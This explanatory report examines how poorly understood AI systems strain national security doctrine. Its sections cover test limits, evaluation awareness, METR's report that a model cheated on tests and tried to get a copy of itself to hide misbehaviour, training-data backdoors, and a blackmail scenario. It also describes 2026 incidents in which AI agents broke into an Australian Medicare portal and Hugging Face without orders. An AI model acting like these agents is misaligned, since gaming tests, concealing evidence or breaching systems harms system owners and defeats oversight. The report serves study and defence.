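# Security threats from poorly understood AI systems and the revision of national security doctrines

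## What national security doctrines assume, and what "poorly understood" means

A national security doctrine is a state's stated principles for identifying threats and deciding how to prevent, deter, withstand and answer them. Governments wrote most of these principles with human adversaries and predictable machines in mind, so the principles fit artificial intelligence (AI) badly. Armed forces, ministries, banks and hospitals now run software that its makers trained rather than wrote, and whose behavior they cannot fully explain or predict. Criminals and rival states can use the same software, and in several incidents in 2026, AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had told them to attack. How much of existing doctrine still works depends on which of its assumptions fail and which aspects of the software people do not understand.

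### Where governments set doctrine down

Few states keep their doctrine in a single document. DCAF (2022), a Geneva centre that advises on the governance of armed forces and police, describes national security policies as high-level documents that set the priorities and values for how a state provides, manages and oversees security. DCAF's *National Security Policy-Making and Gender* lists plan, vision, strategy, concept and doctrine as names for these documents, and distinguishes them from the policy of one institution, such as a defence white paper. In the United States, the executive branch periodically prepares a National Security Strategy, which is deliberately general. The secretary of defense then signs a National Defense Strategy, which turns the broader strategy into priorities for the armed forces.

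Military doctrine is closer to practice. Clingendael (2008), the Dutch institute of international relations, describes it as knowledge drawn mainly from analysing practical experience. In its account, armed forces agree on what they believe is the best way to use military means, teach it to each new generation and use it as a shared basis for action. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Defence Doctrine* is authoritative but leaves room for judgement, and the ministry expects to revise it as circumstances change.

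Cyber strategies and civil-preparedness plans also matter here. A cyber strategy sets out which networks the state protects, which it leaves to their owners, and how it plans to respond to an intrusion. A civil-preparedness plan covers how the population gets power, water, food and medical care during a war or disaster.

Doctrine relies on experience from campaigns and exercises, which is a weakness when there is little experience to draw on. AI applications can change faster than anyone turns such experience into doctrine. In October 2024, Jake Sullivan, then the US National Security Advisor, told officers at the National Defense University that a given military or intelligence application of AI could look fundamentally different six weeks later.

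### Six common assumptions

National security documents differ considerably. *Security and defence policy documents* (2021) compared those published between 1990 and 2019 by countries in the OECD, mostly wealthy democracies, and found them unexpectedly diverse. Marcel De Haas, in *From defence doctrine to national security strategy*, describes a Dutch cabinet whose security priorities were climate change, polarisation and radicalisation, and energy supply. The assumptions below are therefore common but not universal, and governments seldom state them outright.

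1. A threat comes from an actor with intentions. Planners who see a neighbour massing troops ask what its government wants.
2. Analysts can estimate that actor's capabilities. During the Cold War they counted missile silos on satellite photographs.
3. A state's own weapons do what their operators order. A gun crew that fires at a map reference expects the shell to land near it.
4. The victim can trace an attack. Radar and satellites show where a ballistic missile took off, so the victim knows whom to answer.
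5. People have time to decide. In 1983 a Soviet duty officer had long enough to judge that a warning of American missiles was false.
6. The state commands the relevant knowledge and means. The US government directed and paid for the project that built the first atomic bombs.

The definition of a threat includes intention and capability. Reddie, Stephenson and Lim, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, use a scheme common among national security analysts, in which risk is a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence. Threat means who acts and why, vulnerability means where a system may fail or be manipulated, and consequence means the scale and duration of the harm. Only threat requires an actor, so when a program does damage that nobody ordered, an analyst can still describe the vulnerability and the consequence but has no hostile party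 to list under threat.

States test whether weapons obey instead of assuming it. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons calls for rigorous verification of hardware and software, realistic operational testing, and designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, a Cipher Brief article by a former chief AI officer of the US agency that analyses satellite imagery, argues that this standard is already enough for AI if the Pentagon applies it to each intended use. That argument holds only if tests of an AI system predict what it does in the field.

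The 1983 episode shows how little time there can be to assess a warning. The Soviet early-warning system reported an American strike, but the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm to be false. Erin Dumbacher recounts this in an analysis for *Foreign Affairs*, which the Bulgarian news site Dnes.bg relayed in *How Fake Videos Could Lead to the End of the World*. If Petrov had believed the alarm, Soviet leaders would have had grounds to launch. The available time helped only because someone on duty doubted the warning.

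Sullivan said that many of the technological leaps of the past 80 years, including nuclear physics, space exploration and the internet, grew out of public research, funding and procurement. But private companies have driven most of the recent progress in AI. He listed this as one of the features that set AI apart from earlier technologies, along with the speed of its development and deep disagreement among experts about what comes next.

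### Three earlier revisions

Governments have had to give up such assumptions before. Until 1945, a large state could usually call up reserves and convert its factories after an attack, as the United States did after Pearl Harbor. Nuclear weapons, and above all the long-range missiles that carried them from the late 1950s, could do the decisive damage in the first exchange and cut the warning to about half an hour, so states could no longer assume they would have time to decide. The nuclear powers responded by making much of the decision in advance. They built forces able to survive a first strike, promised retaliation and kept early-warning crews on duty around the clock. Deterrence, which means preventing an act by convincing the actor that it would fail or do the actor more harm than good, became the main purpose of these weapons. The search for new ideas had begun within months of the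 war's end, when, as Sullivan recalled, General Eisenhower proposed a National War College "to develop doctrine rather than to accept and follow prescribed doctrine".

On 11 September 2001, nineteen hijackers used four airliners to kill almost 3,000 people in the United States. Al-Qaeda's leader had publicly declared war on the country in the 1990s, so the group's hostility was known, but analysts underestimated its capability. They had looked for the power to do mass harm chiefly in armies, missiles and state budgets, and those measures did not capture the threat from a small group with knives and flying lessons. The US National Security Strategy of 2002 put more emphasis on terrorists and failing states and claimed a right to strike before a threat had fully formed.

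In the spring of 2007, during a dispute with Russia over the removal of a Soviet war memorial, Estonia came under cyberattack. For about three weeks, floods of junk traffic from hijacked computers in many countries blocked the websites of Estonian ministries, banks and newspapers. Estonian ministers blamed Russia, the Russian government denied it, and nobody publicly proved who had given the orders. The assumption that a victim can trace an attack failed in this case, and Estonia's NATO allies could not say whom they would be defending it against. Estonia adopted a national cyber security strategy in 2008, and a group of NATO members set up a cyber defence centre in Tallinn the same year.

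Experts disagree about whether AI calls for a revision on this scale. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a foresight study in partnership with NATO's chief scientist, concludes that military AI adds no new kind of vulnerability to existing cyber risks. It finds that AI's speed and opacity leave more room for human error and miscalculation, but expects damage on the ground to keep driving escalation, whether or not a system uses AI. These conclusions are informed judgement based on interviews, a workshop and scenarios, not evidence from a war. They also concern armed forces that use AI or interfere with it when facing an adversary. A program that acts without orders raises a different problem, because doctrines assume that somebody intended the harm.

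The Federation of American Scientists observes that the disagreement reflects different ideas of what AI is. Some people think the technology is overrated and expect the same of its risks. Others regard it as powerful but normal, and trust that defences will spread over a couple of decades, as they did with earlier technologies. A third group expects systems that far exceed human ability and may escape control, and wants regulation to match.

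### Models, agents and digital societies

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from more than 100 experts, defines a model as a computer program that processes inputs to perform tasks such as predicting or generating text (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026). An AI system combines one or more models with other components. In the report's example, GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system that adds a chat window, filters and web access.

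Today's leading models are neural networks, which are layers of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. Each connection's strength is a number called a weight, and weights make up most of a model's parameters. Developers choose the training data and the target, but an algorithm sets the weights. It runs the model on billions or trillions of examples and adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes. Developers then refine the model, for instance by rewarding the answers that people prefer.

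An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a browser or a command line, to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Unlike a chatbot's mistake, an agent's mistake can take effect without a person acting on it.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run and alter it. The developer cannot recall such a model, and users can remove its safeguards more easily.

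A digital society is one whose government, economy and essential services stop working properly when their computer systems fail. Estonia was well on the way to being one in 2007, so junk internet traffic could become a matter of national security.

### Four meanings of "poorly understood"

Most literally, "poorly understood" means that developers cannot explain a model's internal workings. They can read all of its billions or trillions of parameters, but the model spreads any piece of information across many of them, and researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output. Bengio and colleagues add that the techniques for interpreting models require major simplifying assumptions and can mislead when used incorrectly.

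This kind of ignorance is not always dangerous. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because experience had shown what it did. But mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds, and computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. An armed force that relies on such a system has less reason to assume that its weapons will do as ordered, and may be unable to find the faulty part after a failure.

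Developers also cannot list everything a model can do. Some capabilities appear during training without anyone having predicted them. Others emerge later, when users add software around the model or give it more computing power for each answer. In 2025, several companies released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, although the companies had not shown that the models could do so.

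An intelligence service has an even harder time estimating a rival's AI capabilities, because the rival may not know them either. Counting chips and data centres helps, but less than counting missile silos did, partly because of distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 such examples.

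Even developers who know a model's abilities well may be unable to predict its behaviour in new conditions, partly because of how it is trained. A model may learn to predict the next word of a text, which only partly matches its makers' aim of accurate and helpful answers. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models to sound warm. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or offering unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on standard tests stayed close to those of more reliable models. Other researchers got round safeguards simply by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

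Bengio and colleagues caution that behaviour seen in experiments may not carry over to real use. This applies to good behaviour as well as bad, which matters to security planners because an adversary will look for the conditions that nobody tested.

In the fourth, institutional sense, a system is poorly understood when the government that uses or faces it knows less about it than its developer does. Companies know what data they trained on, which safety problems came up and how the model scored on internal tests, and they keep much of this to themselves, partly for legitimate reasons such as protecting the model from theft. Leading companies also run internal systems more capable than those they offer the public. Outsiders can hardly check by building a comparable model, because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and the cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year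 since 2020. For most governments the developer is also foreign, since almost nine in ten of the notable models of 2024 came from the United States or China.

The assumption that the state has the relevant knowledge fails most plainly here, though this is also the form of ignorance that law can reduce most directly. China, the European Union and the United States have begun to introduce measures that produce more evidence, such as safety evaluations and incident reporting. But disclosure can only pass on what the developer knows, so a ministry that received every internal document would still lack an explanation of how the model works and a full list of its capabilities.

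### Three routes to harm

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as effects on jobs and human autonomy. For national security, a slightly different division, based on how a state can respond, is more practical.

In an unintended action, an AI system does something harmful that nobody told it to do. For example, an agent ordered to obtain a file might break into another organisation's network to get it. The operator may be as surprised as the victim. A threat of retaliation would not have prevented the act, but pressure on the operator to set tighter limits might have.

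Deliberate misuse fits existing doctrine best because a person or state with hostile intentions is behind it. But poor understanding of AI makes that actor's strength harder to estimate. The Federation of American Scientists points out that AI can reduce the time, cost and expertise that a sophisticated cyber operation requires. The old signs of a capable attacker, such as a large staff and long preparation, therefore become less reliable.

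The remaining route is the failure of systems a state relies on. A model may stop working, or give wrong answers that people trust, without an attacker or an agent that oversteps its task. Because a small number of models underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education, one fault can appear in several sectors at once. Deterrence cannot prevent such faults, but resilience, the ability to keep working through a failure and recover afterwards, can limit the harm they do.

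In the first hours, a runaway AI agent, a criminal attack and a supplier's faulty update can look the same from outside. When a hospital network goes down overnight, officials may have to restore it before they know which of these is the cause.

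## Why tests cannot yet establish how an AI system will behave

Developers and governments mainly use evaluations, which are tests of what an AI system can do or tends to do, to look for dangerous faults before the system goes into service. Armed forces trust an artillery shell partly because earlier shells of the same type worked on the firing range. The shell's engineers also have a design that lets them predict what should happen and explain why. AI developers have no such design for a model's behaviour, so they have to rely much more on tests.

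### From training to release

In the first phase of training, a model predicts the next word, or part of a word, in a huge body of text by giving every possible continuation a probability. Developers commonly measure its error as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right word. A probability of 95% gives an error of about 0.05, and a probability of 5% gives an error of about 3. The training algorithm then moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

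Pretraining produces a model that can continue almost any kind of text. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training, in which they may reward both answers that people prefer and solutions that pass an automatic check. The training algorithm makes whatever led to the reward more likely, even when the developers did not intend it. If the reward depends only on passing a set of checks, a program that passes them through a trick gets the same reward as one that solves the problem.

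Developers can reward a model for refusing to help with nerve gas, but they cannot write a rule against it into the model's weights. They have to test the model to find out what it learned. They run standard sets of tasks and hire "red teams", people who try to provoke harmful behaviour. They then fix the problems they find with more training or filters and release the system, and users discover more problems after release. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) point out in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* that agents work through long sessions with many tools, so developers may never see every possible failure before release.

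### What a clean record proves

If a system fails with probability p on each use, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the highest failure rate that a tester who has seen no failures can't rule out with 95% confidence. For large n, this is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. *CORE-RL* (2026), which deals with software trained by reward to control machines, uses the same formula with 90% confidence and finds that about 45 trials without a failure are enough to put the failure rate below 5%.

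If a system completes 3,000 test runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. If people use the system a million times a day, a failure rate at that bound would mean about 1,000 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but the test cannot show which.

| Clean test runs | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures a day this allows at a million uses |
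|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that such tests are still quite useful when the failure is common. If a model shows no failures on 520 prompts, the size of the public test set AdvBench, the odds that it fails on 1 prompt in 200 rather than 1 in 100 rise by a factor of about 14. For rates of 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 1,000, the same result raises the odds by only about 30%. When the higher rate is below roughly 1.4 in 100,000 and the lower rate is half of that, even 100,000 prompts without a failure cannot double the odds.

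Kaur, who works at the security company APIsec's research lab, does not claim to know how often models help with catastrophic weapons. But if the true rate is very low, larger sets of prompts will not establish it, and Kaur thinks the field should look for other kinds of evidence.

A developer may also worry about kinds of failure that have not yet appeared. Li, Hays and colleagues adapt a method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, which can also estimate how many animals belong to unrecorded species. In its simplest form, the method estimates the chance that the next observation shows something new by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. If eight kinds of failure each occurred only once in 2,000 test sessions, the chance that the next session brings a new kind is about 8 in 2,000, or 0.4%.

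Developers tend to check such a number repeatedly and stop when it looks good, which makes the ordinary calculation too optimistic. Li, Hays and colleagues therefore construct an upper bound that stays valid however often the developer looks. On records of real coding agents, their bound was tighter than those from simpler methods. It requires that test tasks match real use, or differ from it in a known way, and that failures can be recognised reliably. It also covers only how often new failures will occur, so a spelling mistake counts the same as a deleted database.

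In security, the hardest of these conditions to meet is that tests match real use, because attackers do not pick inputs at random. Suppose one phrasing in ten million gets a model to give harmful instructions. Testers will almost certainly miss it. If someone finds it and posts it online, the model may fail nearly every time for people who copy it.

### Abilities that the first tests miss

A test result depends on the tester's choices as well as the model. Kaur notes that changing how testers provoke a behaviour, or how they score it, changes the measured rate even when the model stays the same. In *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), which measured whether models can tell a test from ordinary use, questions that brought out this ability well in one model could do no better than chance in another. A fixed set of questions understated the ability by up to 0.08 compared with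 questions chosen for each model, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Test results also depend on a model's settings. Many recent models can use more or less computing effort to reason before they answer. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models exploited loopholes in their tasks somewhat more often when they used more effort. The link was weak and differed considerably between models, so testers cannot simply correct for it.

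This makes a successful attack in a test much stronger evidence than a failed one. A red team that can repeatedly get a model to write working attack code has shown that the model has that ability, but a thousand failed attempts don't rule it out, because the next person may have a better prompt or connect the model to a better tool. Skilled testers can make failed attempts more informative. Kaur illustrates this with invented figures for a technique that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed attempt with it is as informative as about 4,400 ordinary test prompts that produce no harm, when the harm being tested for occurs once in a thousand prompts.

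A published score for a dangerous ability is better read as the minimum a model can do. An intelligence service that tests a rival's open-weight model for a week learns what the model can do after a week's work, while the rival may have spent a year building tools for it. A ministry's own model can also become more capable than its test results showed once somebody connects it to a new database.

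### Models that recognise a test

In 2015 US regulators disclosed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and cut pollution while they lasted. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness, and it may change how the model behaves.

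One way to measure whether models recognise tests is to count how often they mention a test in the reasoning they write before answering. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that such mentions had risen from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues cite a rise from 20% to 80% that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also cite a 2026 Apollo study in which OpenAI's o3 developed this sort of reasoning through training aimed only at improving its abilities. The sizes of the two rises are not comparable because they come from different models and tests.

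*EvalDetectBench*, which has co-authors at the British government's AI Security Institute, more directly measures how well models can tell tests from real use. It uses 746 records of model sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Twelve models read the records and answered questions such as whether the exchange served a real need or an assessment. They scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on the scale where 0.5 is guessing. In each of the three companies' families of closed models, the newest model scored highest.

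The researchers asked the models outright, so they treat the scores as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted. This assumes the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked. The records of real use came from public sources and may not match how any one company's customers use the models.

Counting how often models mention being tested has the opposite weakness, because it misses cases where a model recognises a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined the internal processing of six open-weight models. In each model, a simple mathematical probe could separate test prompts from real conversations at some stage of the processing. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's outputs on a test of honesty contained no sign that the model had recognised the test, and the probe's readings hardly predicted which outputs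 would. Reading a model's written reasoning has generally become a less reliable way to check its behaviour.

Anthropic had the same difficulty with Claude Opus 4.6. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes the company's safety report, which found fewer written mentions of being tested than with the previous model. Anthropic did not treat this as reliable evidence of improvement, because other analyses suggested that the model could often tell tests from real use without writing so. Anthropic again reported "some concerning hints related to evaluation awareness" for a later model, Opus 4.8.

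It is less clear whether recognizing a test changes what models do. *Value Leakage* (2026) measures how far models' own values skew their answers. When researchers added a note before each prompt saying it was part of an evaluation, the bias fell sharply, and it fell in almost all the models they tried. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned a test in their reasoning. These results can both be right, since an explicit note may work as an instruction to be careful, while a passing remark in the model's reasoning may have no effect on the answer.

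Test results could also make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. A model might behave well because it has recognised a test, or badly because nothing in a simulation has real consequences. It might also underperform, leading testers to underestimate a dangerous ability. In at least one case, according to Heidari and colleagues, an outside evaluator declined to judge whether a frontier model had harmful tendencies, because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

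Military testers have some experience with equipment that performs differently on the range than in the field, and they respond by making the range more realistic. This may become harder with AI as models improve, because a more capable model can detect subtler signs that a situation is staged.

### How to score a model that cheats

Testers may disagree about a model's result even when they have a fixed set of tasks and a complete record of what the model did. METR, a US non-profit that measures AI capabilities, expresses a model's ability as a "50% time horizon", which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

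In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that it had detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had previously tested with the same agent software. METR uses "cheating" to mean exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one case, the model put code into its intermediate submissions to reveal a hidden set of checks. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

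METR usually counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting the attempts as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work. Excluding them removed the data for several of the long tasks that mattered most and gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement.

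The right way to count cheating depends partly on what the tester wants to know. A company that wants working software should count a cheat as a failure. For a security service that wants to know whether a model can get into places it has no permission to enter, finding the hidden answers is part of the skill being tested. The 270-hour figure is unreliable either way, because it is far beyond the longest tasks in the suite.

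METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the general trend in AI and on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication. METR says both sides understood this as a check for confidential information, and that the review changed none of its conclusions. But it notes that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information, and it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

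METR was reassured that the model misbehaved fairly openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse misbehaviour. It would worry more if future models seemed much better behaved, since they might have learned to avoid detection. In some of the incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR thinks that telling real improvement from better concealment requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which ordinary pre-release tests do not provide.

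### Behaviour planted in the training data

An attacker can also deliberately plant behaviour in a model by slipping documents into its training data, a technique called data poisoning. Much of the training text comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. The aim is often to create a backdoor, which makes the model behave normally until a particular phrase, called the trigger, appears in the input.

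Earlier research assumed that to poison a model, an attacker would need to control a fixed share of its training data, such as 0.1%, which for a large model would be an impractical amount of text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) tested that assumption. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data and repeated each set-up three times.

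Each poisoned document opened with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then a few hundred random words and word fragments. A successful attack would make the trained model write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

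The researchers chose gibberish because it is easy to measure, though it is more a nuisance than a threat. They found a similar pattern with more purposeful behaviour. In one experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In another, they poisoned the later training of an existing model with 8 billion parameters so that it complied with harmful requests only when the trigger was present.

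No one yet knows whether the number stays near 250 for frontier models, which are much larger. The researchers also controlled the training data themselves, whereas a real attacker would have to get the documents past a company's filters. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had planted it.

An ordinary evaluation will not contain the trigger. There are about 141 trillion possible strings of ten lower-case letters, so a tester who does not know the right one will practically never type it. Trying similar strings does not help much, since the German backdoor rarely responded to them. The 3/n rule still holds for ordinary users, who will not type the trigger by accident, but it offers no protection against the person who planted the trigger and can use it at any time.

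### What researchers can see inside a model

If tests can miss a backdoor, or if a model can behave well in tests but not elsewhere, it would help to look inside the model. Interpretability research tries to do this. One advance is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a tool that Gurnee and colleagues introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) and applied mainly to Anthropic's Claude models.

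Each layer of a model passes a long list of numbers to the next. The researchers calculated how a small change in a layer's numbers would affect the words the model produces, now or later. They averaged this effect over 1,000 varied prompts to get a fixed translation from each layer's activity into words. When they apply it to a running model, they get a short list of words that the model's current activity makes it more likely to use at some point, though those words may not appear in its answer.

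The researchers then tested whether these patterns affect the model's answers. In one test, they asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Neither the prompt nor the answer contained the word "spider", but the lens showed it partway through the model's processing. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6, so the pattern was an intermediate step in producing the answer.

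The lens has also been used to study evaluation awareness. In a staged scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 handles a company's email and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Earlier Claude models sometimes threatened to blackmail him, but Sonnet 4.5 never did. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. Anthropic's summary of the research, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), reports that the model threatened blackmail in some runs when the team switched off the patterns linked to recognising a test. This is stronger evidence than a count of written mentions, because the researchers intervened and saw the behaviour change. But it comes from one model in one contrived scenario, and switching off patterns such as "fictional" may affect more than the recognition of a test.

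In another experiment, researchers trained a model to write subtly sabotaged code. Even when the model gave unremarkable answers to ordinary requests, the lens showed words such as "secretly" and "fraud", which it did not show in an unmodified model. This suggests that it may be possible to find planted behaviour without knowing the trigger, but the researchers already knew that this model had a fault. Searching a model that nobody suspects is harder, and a backdoor that only produces gibberish may not involve any telltale words.

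The lens also has gaps, several of which Gurnee and colleagues point out. It can identify only concepts that match a single token, a word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary. In roughly the first third of the layers, its output is mostly noise. The patterns it reveals make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, and a model without them can still write fluently and recall facts. An alarming word on the list therefore gives investigators a reason to look further, but its absence does not show that the model is safe. The lens also does not provide a failure rate like those engineers set for brakes or reactor valves.

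Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research on language models at Google DeepMind, independently reproduced some of the findings on an open-weight model. The replication matters because Anthropic was otherwise studying its own products. The lens needs access to a model's internal activity, and customers of a closed model see only its output. A government can therefore run the lens on any open-weight model it can download, but for a closed model it needs the developer's cooperation, which a company in a rival state is unlikely to give.

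## AI agents that break into systems nobody told them to attack

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed that their AI agents had taken unauthorised actions during training or tests, and some had broken into other organisations' computers. These were AI control incidents, in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that breach its operator's limits. Under national security doctrine, a state should look for an actor with hostile intentions, but the developers say that nobody intended these break-ins.

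In the best-documented cases, the agent began with a legitimate task. An agent repeatedly issues a command, reads the result and chooses the next command. If a website refuses a request, the agent receives the refusal as text, much like an error message from a faulty program, and training has rewarded it for getting past errors. A human researcher would usually accept the refusal, but the agent may look for another way in. Once it finds one on somebody else's server, the research has become an intrusion. The operator may see only the finished answer, while the victim sees unusual traffic without knowing who is behind it.

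Training can strengthen this habit. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that had to recreate a software package. It found a flaw in the test set-up and copied the original package. Just before submitting, it asked in its written reasoning whether this was allowed, and decided that it only needed to solve the task. It received a high reward. OpenAI later found that attempts to find hidden files and probe the limits of the tools became more frequent during one training run, and that the training reinforced them. The company thinks this may have contributed to the intrusions that followed.

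### The Medicare statistics portal

Services Australia, the agency responsible for Australia's public health insurance programme, Medicare, ran a website where researchers could look up aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies. In June 2026, OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. The company gave the model research questions to answer from published statistics. According to an OpenAI statement reported in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), one question was how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria.

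The agent had trouble finding the figure. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body. It then turned to the Medicare portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia (still 18 June in the United States), according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that the portal's blocks were clearly telling the agent "no" and that it found a way round them.

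Once inside, the agent kept looking for the spending figure. It ran commands on the server, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached anyone's medical records, and the government said it had accessed no personal information. WSVN's *OpenAI’s breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the information "not particularly sensitive" and said it had since become public.

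OpenAI first told Services Australia by email that it had no evidence the model had accessed any credentials, but its statement later in September listed credentials among what the model had retrieved. The error could have mattered even though the statistics were harmless, because a defender who believes no credentials have leaked has less reason to replace them.

OpenAI found the breach only because the Hugging Face intrusion in July led it to search its older records. The review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The security team had recorded the Medicare case internally by 12 August, but the company did not tell Australia until 10 September, when it emailed a Services Australia address for security tips from the public. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI said it had spent the time "validating and investigating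 the facts".

OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42 a.m. and described a "security vulnerability". Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* notes that staff checked the inbox once a day and that it also attracted hoaxes. They found the message the following afternoon, almost 36 hours later. After a weekend they began checking whether the flaw was real, and on 15 September they confirmed it and reported it to the Australian Cyber Security Centre. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email.

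| Stage | Approximate length |
|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record | 8 weeks |
| From the internal record to the email | 4 weeks |
| From the email to the Prime Minister's office | 9 days |
| From the Prime Minister's office to the public announcement on 24 September | 5 days |

Most of the delay came before any Australian official could have acted on a warning from OpenAI. The government depended on the foreign company to learn of the breach because its own security agencies had not detected it, and Albanese said an inquiry would examine why. It also depended on OpenAI to understand the breach. Government Services Minister Katy Gallagher said that even after the email, the government was not confident it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing on 22 September.

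OpenAI's review also found activity on three other Australian sites. Marles said these interactions appeared "entirely normal", but OpenAI's later statement casts some doubt on that. At the Institute of Health and Welfare, its agents tried and failed to get past access controls. At the Victorian Department of Health, they found an exposed access key and used it to retrieve survey statistics, and OpenAI could not say how much of this the department had meant to be accessible. At the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, a public mapping tool returned configuration details and logs. OpenAI reported no access to individual medical or crime records at any of the three sites.

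The damage was trivial by the standards of state espionage. Marles said the data had not been "behind a particularly high fence", but he was worried that the agent had broken in without being asked. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports that in November the government accepted 18 recommendations, including one to consider mandatory reporting of such incidents.

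### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Unlike the Medicare agent, these agents were told to attack something, but their assigned target was a set of practice programs inside OpenAI's own test environment.

The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent has to use to retrieve a hidden string of characters called a flag. Some tasks may have no solution, and before the incident OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once, many of them for several days, and meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet.

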